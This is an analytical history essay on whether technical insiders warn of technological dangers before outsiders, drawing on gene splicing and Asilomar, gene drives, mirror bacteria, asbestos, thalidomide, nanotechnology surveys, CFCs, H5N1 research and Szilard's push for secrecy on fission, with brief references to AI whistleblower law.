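# When technical insiders warn of danger before outsiders do

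## What counts as a technical insider, an alarm and a first warning?

The people who build or study a technology usually understand it first, so they are well placed to notice its dangers. In the early 1970s, when few people outside biology had heard of gene splicing (joining DNA from different organisms in the laboratory), molecular biologists warned one another, and then the scientific authorities, that it might create harmful microbes. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) showed that the forecasts of global warming that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were mostly accurate, while the company's public statements cast doubt on the science.

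Any explanation of why the public heard a warning from the biologists and doubt from the oil company depends on what "insider", "warning" and "first" mean. Each word has several ordinary meanings, and who warned first can change with the meaning chosen.

### Three ways of being inside

A person can be a technical insider in three senses. The first is having expertise in the field, which lets a person see what a new result makes possible. The second is working for the laboratory, company or agency that makes the technology. The third is knowing unpublished facts about the technology. A senior engineer at a weapons laboratory is an insider in all three senses, but a person can easily be an insider in only one.

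Robert Pollack, for example, was teaching a summer course on animal cells and viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971. One of his students, Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Pollack insisted that the experiment stop and contacted Berg to tell him so. Pollack was an insider in the field, since he knew tumour viruses well enough to see the problem at once, but he did not work for the developer, Berg's laboratory. He had inside knowledge of the experiment only because Mertz happened to mention her plans.

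Whether Pollack counts as an insider therefore depends on the definition. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) counts only employees of the organisation at fault as insiders. It lists Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, as an outsider, and its definition would make Pollack one too. The sociologist Robert Merton objected to this sort of distinction in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), calling doctrines that rest on a single affiliation or status "necessarily unstable and inadequate". He was discussing claims that only members of a race, sex or religion can understand that group, so his argument applies to laboratories only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since scientists also hold several memberships at once.

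A technical insider is someone whose own work gives them expert or non-public knowledge of a technology before others have it. Insiders often work for the technology's developer, but a university scientist with no tie to the company may also be one, and the company's payroll clerk is not. An expert stops being an insider once the same knowledge is in textbooks.

An outsider is anyone without that access, such as a scientist in another field, a doctor, a regulator, a journalist, a campaigner or a person exposed to the harm. Outsiders may know more than insiders about the harm itself. A doctor who treats sick workers can learn that a substance is poisonous before the chemist who made it does.

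### Alarms and whistleblowing

An alarm is a statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made to people who could act on it. A biologist raises an alarm by warning a laboratory head, a funder or a minister, but not by writing in a private diary. Warnings addressed to all of humanity are harder to classify. Yearley (2020), in *Political, Ethical, and Societal Aspects of Issuing Warnings to Humanity*, argues that humanity is not the unified entity that scientists address in such warnings, and that citizens may be unable to do what the scientists ask. An open letter to the world still counts as an alarm if governments or companies are likely to read it, but the date it reached them matters more than the date of the letter.

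A warning counts as an alarm even if the danger never appears, and a history that leaves out such warnings will make insiders look wiser than they are. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* cites a review of 88 alleged false alarms that confirmed only four as false. That is some evidence against the charge that early warnings are mostly scares. But the agency was arguing for earlier action on weaker evidence, and disputed alarms are not a representative sample of all alarms, so the review can't show how often alarms are false.

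Alarms overlap with whistleblowing but are not the same thing. A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses its wrongdoing or dangers to someone able to act. The best-known definition, from the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli in 1985, is narrower and covers only illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* gives that definition alongside another, in which whistleblowing means releasing non-public information outside the normal channels as a moral protest. Pollack fits neither definition. He did not belong to Berg's laboratory, and he accused nobody of misconduct, since no rule yet forbade the experiment.

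This difference matters in law, because a person who reports a danger may have no offence to point to. Some statutes cover such reports. US law on government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government might run a project to build human-level AI. The requirement that the danger be "specific" is hard to meet for someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but cannot put odds on it. The study therefore takes up a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely.

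California's AI law, SB-53, defines the danger by its size. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), the threshold is a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. The law also limits the risk to particular pathways, a restriction that AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, would prefer to avoid.

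### The stages of an alarm

Most alarms reach several audiences in turn. Someone worries privately, mentions the concern to colleagues, reports it to an employer or a government body, and finally speaks in public. Yi's history of gene splicing has a name for each stage.

| Stage | Who, and to whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private worry | Janet Mertz had reservations about where genetic engineering might lead | About 1970, by her own account in 1977 |
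| Word to colleagues | Robert Pollack, to Paul Berg | Summer 1971 |
| Report to an authority | Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired a scientific conference, to the US National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine | 1973 |
| Public statement | Berg and other biologists, in an open letter that asked colleagues to defer some experiments | 1974 |

Who warned first depends on what counts as a warning. If a private conversation counts, it was Pollack. If it must be a formal report, it was Singer and Söll. If it must call for a halt to experiments, it was Berg, whose letter the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes as an appeal to the scientific community. Berg is an odd entry in the table because Pollack had warned him in 1971, three years before Berg's name appeared on the most famous warning.

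Even within one stage, accounts can differ on what came first. Many start with the conference that Singer and Söll chaired in June 1973. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* starts two years earlier, at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, in July and August 1971, where Berg lectured on his work and about eighty people debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. Pollack had raised his objection only weeks before that debate.

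Who gave the first warning also depends on which danger is meant. In November 1969 Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith, who had just isolated a single bacterial gene at Harvard, warned the public about the social and ethical consequences of manipulating human genes. This was well before Pollack objected privately, but he was worried about a cancer-causing bacterium, not the misuse of genetics on people. Similarly, who first warned about asbestos depends on the disease. The European Environment Agency dates the identification of asbestosis to between 1906 and 1929, of lung cancer from asbestos to 1955, and of mesothelioma, another cancer, to 1960.

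A first warning is therefore the earliest documented alarm about a given danger, with its audience stated. This definition can miss earlier warnings, because letters to academies survive in archives but telephone calls mostly do not. Dating alarms by their public stage will make insiders seem slower than they were. Not everyone goes through the stages in order. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one there.

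### Four conditions and a three-step test

Four conditions are candidates for the reason why insiders warn first.

- Novelty: when a technology is very new, only the people working on it understand it well enough to see what could go wrong. If novelty is the reason, insiders should warn first in the early years and lose their lead as outside experts catch up.
- Secrecy: a company or government that hides a technology also hides the evidence of its dangers. If secrecy is the reason, the first warning should come from someone inside the secret, however able the outside experts are.
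- University employment: university scientists do not depend on sales of the technology, and their profession rewards them for publishing. If that is the reason, they should warn sooner than company scientists who know the same facts.
- Career security: people speak when they stand to lose little in job, money, reputation or legal position. If security is the reason, then among insiders who share the same knowledge and the same worry, the well-protected should speak before the exposed.

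Secrecy and career security both have some support as explanations before anyone looks at a case. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes whistleblowing as particularly effective where one side holds information that the other lacks, as one would expect if secrecy matters. In *Protecting early warners and late victims*, Cranor writes of scientists who were harassed for their early warnings, and finds some evidence that fear of harassment discourages young scientists from entering controversial fields. Such harassment is a form of retaliation, meaning punishment by an employer or a profession for speaking. If Cranor is right, retaliation silences some people by keeping them from becoming insiders.

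The European Environment Agency lists the novelty of technologies among the barriers to timely action, but a technology too new for outsiders to understand may also be too new for insiders to judge. The effects of different conditions are also hard to separate. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), US whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public-sector than for private-sector employees. Someone who moves from a public post to a company may therefore change employer and legal position at once, and we cannot tell from a single case which change mattered.

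A three-step test helps to distinguish the conditions. An insider warns first only if they know before others, judge the thing dangerous, and decide that speaking is worth the risk. Novelty and secrecy mainly affect whether insiders know first, and career security mainly affects whether they speak. University employment could affect whether they speak and also how they judge the danger, since a scientist with no stake in the product has less reason to think well of it.

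Berg's case in 1971 shows why judging the danger should count as a separate step. He knew about the planned experiment before almost anyone. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he heard Pollack out politely but saw no reason for alarm, because countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects and the virus had even got into early batches of polio vaccine with no apparent harm. He had the knowledge and the standing to speak, but he thought the work was safe. Exxon's scientists did judge that there was a danger, and they warned their executives.

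The risk of speaking up depends on the audience, so a person can pass the test at one stage and fail it at the next. Telling a colleague carries little risk, while a statement to a newspaper may end a career. In *Organizational dissidence*, Near and Miceli (1985) based their model of whistleblowing on members who already believe they have evidence of wrongdoing. That suits a study of who reports a fraud, but for a new technology it starts too late, because it leaves out people who never learned of the danger and those who, like Berg, looked at it and were not worried.

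A scientist who saw no danger and one who saw it but kept quiet look the same from outside, because neither raised an alarm. Only memos, letters and later testimony can distinguish them, and testimony given after a disaster is suspect because almost everyone would prefer to have been worried beforehand.

### Selecting on the outcome

Selecting on the outcome means studying only the cases in which somebody gave a warning. This leaves out the insiders who stayed silent, so researchers cannot tell why some insiders gave warnings and others did not.

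To find out whether job security makes insiders more likely to warn, a historian has to compare the share of secure insiders who warned with the share of those without secure jobs who did, and both shares depend on counting the people who stayed silent. Suppose that 100 insiders know of a danger, that 80 have secure jobs and 20 do not, and that one in ten of each group warns. Eight people with secure jobs and two without them speak. A historian who studies only those ten finds that 80% had secure jobs and may conclude that security makes people speak, although in this example it made no difference.

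Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose disclosures succeeded, because they drew their thirty cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They call this fault "selecting for the dependent variable". The sample omits people who reported wrongdoing without effect and cases that nobody reported. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording unsuccessful early attempts within each case and noting what they could about colleagues who chose not to report, but the data on colleagues was too sparse and imprecise to publish as separate fields. Their finding that at least 90% of whistleblowers were employees therefore does not show how many employees knew and said nothing.

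A better design starts from everyone who could have spoken up. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires returned by nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations to compare those who reported wrongdoing they had seen with those who saw it but did not report it. Observers were more likely to report when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious, which broadly fits the knowing and judging steps. But the study concerns wrongdoing inside organisations, and it is unclear whether the same holds for a danger that is still hypothetical.

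It is too late to survey the molecular biologists of 1971. The closest substitute is to look in each historical case for people who knew the same things as the person who warned but stayed silent, and to include technologies whose harm came to light without an insider alarm. Silent insiders leave the fewest records, so any count of them is a minimum.

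## Do insiders warn first when a technology is too new for outside experts?

Before 1971 nobody had tried to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. No doctor had seen a patient made ill by such a bacterium, no inspector had rules about making one, and no branch of science studied what might go wrong. The danger could only be inferred from one planned experiment, and in practice only a molecular biologist would hear of the plan and understand it.

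Novelty can give insiders a lead, but that lead ends once the harm is visible. After a product has been in use for some years, serious harm turns up in workers' lungs, in newborn babies or in death statistics. A factory inspector, a children's doctor or an epidemiologist can then notice it without knowing how the product is made.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, based a well-known dilemma on the same observation. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argued that people know too little about a new technology's harmful effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has been widely sold, people have arranged their habits around it, and groups with an interest in it obstruct control. One of the article's main objections is that a new technology need not carry a new kind of risk. If an unfamiliar factory process gives off a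 familiar pollutant, a toxicologist who has never seen the process can still predict what the pollutant will do. Novelty should therefore give insiders a long lead only when the harm would also come about in a new way.

### Gene splicing, 1971 to 1975

In June 1971, Mertz told Pollack's class that her laboratory was almost able to copy mammalian genes in bacteria. Pollack objected to Berg and, that same month, drafted a letter to the journals *Nature* and *Science* with a colleague, Joseph Sambrook. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) reprints part of the letter, in which they called the dangers of such work "immense" and asked scientists to give up some of their right to follow their curiosity wherever it led. They never sent it because they feared that James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who ran the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory,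 would take it as criticism and retaliate. Had they sent it, the public warning might have come three years earlier.

Berg took some months to change his mind. In October 1971 David Jackson, a researcher in his laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. According to Yi, this was the first molecule anyone had made from the DNA of two unrelated species. That winter Berg consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had taken part in discussions about biological weapons, and suspended the work. Nobody in the laboratory put the molecule into bacteria or animal cells. Berg later told Discover that he had decided he could not know whether the experiment was completely safe.

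Mertz had already dropped her original plan. In 1972 she and a colleague found a much simpler way to join pieces of DNA, and she used it to make the SV40 hybrid again. When someone asked at a meeting that August whether she had put the hybrid into *E. coli*, she replied that she had destroyed it in a steriliser because of the hazard. By destroying it, she may have lost the chance to be the first person to clone a gene.

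Others who knew the same facts reached different conclusions. In January 1973 Berg helped organise a first conference at the Asilomar centre in California on the hazards of working with tumour viruses. He told the audience that failing at least to define the hazards would be playing Russian roulette with other people's health. Francis Black of Yale answered that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. After the meeting Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

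The technique then left Berg's control. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco joined two bacterial plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the result. Boyer announced this in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting in New Hampshire. Time reported that until then little news of the work had reached anyone but molecular biologists, and what did appear was in journals that lay readers could hardly follow. A majority of attendees voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences of their concern. Singer and Söll (1973) wrote to the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that scientists could now join DNA from diverse sources and might create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary.

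Their draft described certain hybrid molecules as "potentially hazardous". Berg thought this was too strong because nobody knew whether the molecules were hazardous, and he suggested that Singer add that there was no sign of a hazard yet. *Science* published the milder wording that such molecules "may prove hazardous".

The press learned of the risks from insiders. The Spectator (1973) reported the hypothetical risks to British readers in October, relying on a Dr Ziff, who had attended the New Hampshire meeting. Ziff stressed that the risks were untested and that the body has defences against foreign DNA. At this stage, journalists could pass on the warning but had no independent way to arrive at it.

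However, knowing the technique did not make most scientists think about its dangers. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes how researchers telephoned Berg for the materials and told him about what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked whether they had considered the risk, he found that they had not thought about it at all. These callers were technical insiders with the same facts as Berg. We know about their calls only because Berg talked about them, and there must have been other laboratories that never called.

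Handler asked Berg for advice, and in April 1974 Berg brought a small group together at MIT. In July the group published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group also asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, and requested an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might end worthwhile research.

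Eleven people signed, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer. The last two had made gene splicing easy enough for almost any laboratory to do, so their signatures are good evidence that the technology's makers saw a danger. No outsider had given the same warning earlier.

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 and spent most of their time on how to keep engineered microbes inside the laboratory. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the published summary, gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with potential biohazards. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the genetic engineering of people and military uses of gene splicing were off the agenda. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research,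 but did not.

On the last evening a group of lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, argued that society should weigh the risks against the benefits, and that the people in the room were not competent to do so. That night the organisers drafted a plan that sorted experiments into four levels of risk and required stricter containment at each higher level. Nearly everyone accepted it, the pause ended, and the NIH issued its first full guidelines in June 1976.

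Events up to this point fit the novelty explanation well. Insiders knew first, and every early public account came from them. But they had also chosen which danger to discuss. Mertz had originally worried about where genetic engineering of people might lead, but at Asilomar that topic was raised only to be excluded.

### Who stopped worrying first

Watson changed sides before there was much evidence for doing so. By the time of the 1975 conference he thought himself a "jackass" for having signed the Berg letter, and he wanted the pause lifted whether or not the scientists agreed on guidelines. He later described the moratorium as a silly emotional response. Berg changed his mind more slowly. In September 1977 he sent Daniel Nathans, another signatory, four drafts of a letter on recombinant DNA (Berg 1977), and by then he was telling others that he had changed his assessment of the risks.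 Berg (1979) assured Senator Harrison Schmitt that his early concerns had "long been dissipated". He opposed any federal, state or local law to regulate the research, and now believed that society had more to fear from government intrusion into science than from gene splicing.

Public alarm grew as the signatories became less worried. Time reported that the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had reassured people, but newspapers that had ignored the story then ran scare headlines. One critic compared the scientists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Wald (1976), in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, opened his case against the research by reminding a Cambridge audience that the present order of life was the product of three billion years of slow, painful evolution. Time quoted Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at Caltech, warning that biologists had become the keepers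 of "great and terrible power".

The dispute over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether outsiders could catch up with the experts. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and in the summer of 1976 the city council halted the riskier work for some months and appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a homemaker. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, report that the board met for over four months, heard 75 hours of testimony, and then let the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. Sheldon Krimsky, a member, complained that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and extrapolation from little data. About two and a half years after the Berg letter, these laypeople had learned enough to find weak points in what the experts told them, but they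 had needed the experts to tell them there was a problem.

The people who raised the alarm lost their fear while others gained it. One explanation is that new evidence reassured them. Berg's case in 1977 rested on near-unanimous agreement among experts in infectious disease and epidemiology that adding a bit of foreign DNA to K12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories, could not make it cause disease or even settle in the human gut. Later experience supports this judgment. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) count millions of experiments in twenty years without a documented hazard to public health, and concede that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. Berg and Singer had taken part in the dispute, but other people would probably have noticed an epidemic.

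Park and Thacher instead argued that scientists whose careers depended on exploiting a discovery quickly had a reason to be optimistic about it. They offered no data and published in the magazine of an activist group, Science for the People. Their explanation fits Watson better than Berg, who gave up an experiment in 1971 when nobody could have forced him to. But by 1977 Berg also had something to protect. Several cities were debating local restrictions, and by 1978 Congress had sixteen bills before it. His letter to Schmitt is mostly about lost time and scientists leaving for foreign laboratories. Both explanations may be true of Berg, and his letters do not show how much each contributed.

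The critics also had different concerns from the signatories. In the Berg letter, the signatories had asked whether engineered microbes would survive, spread and cause disease, a question that experiments could answer. Signer told television viewers in 1977 that the real issue was whether to do the work at all, so no test of K12 could have reassured him.

Not all the critics were outsiders. George Wald was a Harvard biologist and a Nobel laureate, though he did not work on gene splicing. According to the National Library of Medicine, Sinsheimer called the NIH guidelines inadequate while his own laboratory did experiments that Singer and Berg regarded as recombinant DNA work. The insiders who had warned first seem to have been the first reassured, but not all insiders were reassured.

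The source of the reassurance fits poorly with the novelty explanation. The people whose judgement persuaded Berg knew how gut bacteria behave, and that knowledge was older than gene splicing. They might have answered part of the question in 1971 if somebody had asked them. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids in bacteria and sat on one of Asilomar's working groups, recalled that the interests of virologists had dominated the discussions there. Molecular biologists learned of the experiments before infectious-disease specialists did, but they understood the danger poorly and said so in 1974.

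### Gene drives and mirror bacteria

In two later cases in biology, the makers of a technology also warned about it before any harm had occurred. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it, and one that damages fertility could wipe out a population of mosquitoes. In 2013 and 2014, two groups of researchers independently realised that the gene-editing tool CRISPR made such drives practical. Kevin Esvelt, then a researcher at Harvard, kept the idea to himself for a month and did not tell even his supervisor, according to Pollack and Cobb. The other group, at the University of California, San Diego, considered not publishing.

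Esvelt and his colleagues chose to publish the idea before demonstrating it. Their 2014 article, *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, described how such a drive would work and what safeguards it would need, and a companion article in *Science* called for public discussion and regulation before anyone released one. Unlike Pollack, Esvelt was warning about his own invention. Austin Burt, a geneticist at Imperial College London, had done the same in 2003, when he proposed building gene drives from a different kind of gene and cautioned that nobody should use the technology lightly. Campaigners outside the field took up the issue after the scientists had publicised it.

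Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. The proteins in every known organism consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of these molecules. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In December 2024 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 co-authors published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They argued that nobody should make such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and had stopped.

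Her co-authors included people who study immunity, plant disease and the evolution of microbes. In 1974, the signatories were mostly molecular biologists, and the specialists in infection came in later. Her group's warning is more credible because the people best able to say that the fear was exaggerated helped write it.

The earliest public mention of the danger came in 2010, fourteen years before the scientists' joint statement, when the journalist John Bohannon described both the promise and the threat of mirror cells in *Wired*. His source for the danger was an insider, as *The Spectator*'s had been in 1973. He drew on George Church, a Harvard geneticist who hoped to make the cells. The article had little effect. In 2025 scientists, funders and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss where to draw the line on research. Not every maker agrees on where that should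 be. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that year against stopping work on mirror molecules, which are far simpler than a living cell.

Besides being new, gene splicing, gene drives and mirror bacteria all raised fears about living things that could escape from a laboratory and reproduce, so a single experiment might do the damage before anyone sold a product. Researchers and their neighbours would be among the first victims. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists dangers from research itself, rather than from later products, among those that societies have handled more easily. Perhaps biologists warned early because the danger was in their own laboratories, in which case newness is only part of the explanation. The later warners also knew about Asilomar, so the three cases are not independent.

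### Asbestos and thalidomide

When a technology harms people in ordinary use, outsiders have usually seen the harm first. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, eight years before the earliest date the European Environment Agency gives for the identification of asbestosis. She did not need to know how a factory spun the fibre, because she could see the dust and the sick workers.

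Thalidomide, a sedative that its West German maker began to sell in 1957, was still new when doctors exposed its danger. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a children's doctor in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the drug to severe limb malformations in newborns. Both were outsiders in that they had no access to the company's research, but they saw the patients.

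A technology's age in years is a poor measure of its novelty. Thalidomide was still a new drug after four years, and gene splicing was about as old when the Cambridge board met to consider it. But many pregnant women had taken thalidomide by then, whereas nobody had caught anything from an engineered bacterium. Insiders have an advantage until the technology harms someone, which for a drug may take only a few months.

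### What nanotechnologists thought about their own field

Surveys can show how many insiders are worried but say nothing, while historical cases show only those who spoke. In the 2000s, nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of billionths of a metre, was still new enough for researchers to run such a survey. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele et al., 2007) compared a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults with a postal survey of 363 leading US nanotechnology scientists and engineers.

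The scientists expected more benefits from nanotechnology than the public did, but they also worried more about two dangers. About 30% of them were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15%. The public worried more about matters such as privacy and jobs. This roughly fits the novelty explanation, because most Americans knew little about nanotechnology in 2007, and it takes technical knowledge to see the two dangers that worried the scientists more.

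The gaps are modest, though, and most of the scientists did not share either concern. Ticking a box on a questionnaire is also much easier than issuing a warning. Grouping all scientists together may hide a division between those who make a material and those who study its effects on living things.

Maria Powell found such a division when she interviewed scientists in both groups for *New risk or old risk, high risk or no risk?* (2007). Those who developed nanomaterials, whom she called upstream scientists, tended to think the materials posed no new or substantial risk. Downstream scientists, such as toxicologists, were more inclined to think the risks might be new and not yet understood. Because she selected the interviewees, the study cannot show how common either view was, but it suggests that the worry in Scheufele's survey may not have been spread evenly across the field.

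Powell's division resembles the one in 1971 between Pollack, who had no stake in the experiment, and Berg, who was planning it. Pollack and Cobb give another example, from 2014. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, heard a researcher describe a virus that mice inhaled, which carried CRISPR components into their lungs to give them a form of lung cancer. The thought that students might be handling such a virus frightened her. She knew the tool as well as anyone, but she was not running the experiment. Esvelt and Adamala are exceptions, since they warned about their own work. If there is a rule, it is that the person most likely to warn about a new technology has enough expertise to follow the work but is not the one doing it.

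### When novelty is not enough

Many new technologies drew no alarm from the people who made them. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were new around 1930, and their makers promoted them as safe because they were neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974, the year of the Berg letter, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland at the University of California, Irvine, calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, though nobody had yet observed the damage. They did not make CFCs and had no inside information from anyone who did. Outsiders can therefore foresee a danger before anyone has observed it, if they know the relevant science and the technology is publicly known.

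Work on the H5N1 bird flu virus shows how quickly outsiders can react to something that is new even to specialists. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced in September 2011 that his team had engineered a version of the virus that passed easily between mammals, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin soon presented similar results. According to *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020), they wanted to learn how easily H5N1 could become a more serious threat to the public. Both men knew what they had made before almost anyone else did, but other scientists and security experts were the ones who became concerned that the papers could serve as a blueprint for terrorists.

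By November 2011 a US government advisory board had recommended that the journals leave out the methods, the first such restriction it had requested since its creation in 2005. The makers joined in after others had objected, when leading influenza laboratories agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012. Two months later the board reversed itself and supported full publication. Critics attributed the reversal to pressure from scientists.

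The technology was as new in 2011 as gene splicing had been in 1971, and the feared harm was just as hypothetical. Its novelty gave the makers a head start that lasted from their experiments until Fouchier spoke at the Malta conference. Outside virologists and security specialists then formed their own judgement and acted on it within about two months, because they already understood pandemics and had lacked only news of the experiments.

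## Does secrecy make insiders warn first or keep them quiet?

Fouchier's critics learned of his bird flu experiments because he described them at a conference. If a weapons laboratory had done the same work, they might not have heard of it for decades. Secrecy can therefore keep a danger known only to insiders for far longer than novelty does, but it also gives them reasons not to warn anyone.

Secrecy leaves insiders as the only people able to warn, but it also makes warning riskier. A physicist who describes a secret weapon to a newspaper risks prison, and an oil company scientist who releases internal memos risks dismissal and a lawsuit. In the three-step test, secrecy makes insiders more likely to know first and less likely to speak. It can also keep knowledge from insiders, because secret programmes often divide the work so that each person sees only a part.

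Together, the two effects imply that either insiders warn first or nobody warns in time. This is a weak prediction because it allows for both a warning and silence, but it does rule out outsiders finding the danger first. It also suggests looking for private warnings, since someone who cannot speak in public may still speak to a superior or a minister who already knows the secret. That could happen in a bomb project, an oil company, or an AI company with an unreleased model.

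### Szilard asks physicists to keep a secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard warned about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei, if each nucleus that broke up set off more than one other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He told officials that there was a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.

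Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" The two men had the same facts but judged them differently. Both wanted to be conservative, Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

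On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. His letter mentioned bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He presented the letter as only a precaution, to explain a cable he might send later. Two days after that, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

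Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. According to the US Energy Department's OSTI, he was working there on a three-month guest appointment and borrowed money. He later wrote that he had little doubt the world was "headed for grief". Edward Teller, Victor Weisskopf and Eugene Wigner, all refugees from central Europe, joined his campaign. Fermi still objected but agreed to delay the Columbia papers because the majority wanted it.

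On 31 March Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. A second cable, to the British physicist Patrick Blackett, justified the delay by a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe. Blackett promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

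Joliot refused because he believed in open science and feared that other groups would publish first and leave him without money for research on nuclear power. He had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the French result. He later wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons.

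Weart shows that George Thomson then decided to warn the British government, while in Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two chemists wrote to the War Office. Open publication produced more alarms to governments in a few weeks than Szilard had managed in five years. It also helped to start official nuclear research in Germany, the country he most feared. A government that is warned a weapon is possible also learns that it could have one. Szilard's own best-known alarm, the letter he wrote for Albert Einstein to sign in 1939, encouraged the United States to start building a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

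The public could have read about the danger at almost the same time as the physicists. On 24 February 1939 an American news agency, Science Service, sent out a story with a headline about a possible explosive chain reaction. The attempt to stop publication became public later. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb that the US government released after Hiroshima, credits the effort to a small group of foreign-born physicists. It includes Fermi, although he had argued against secrecy at every stage.

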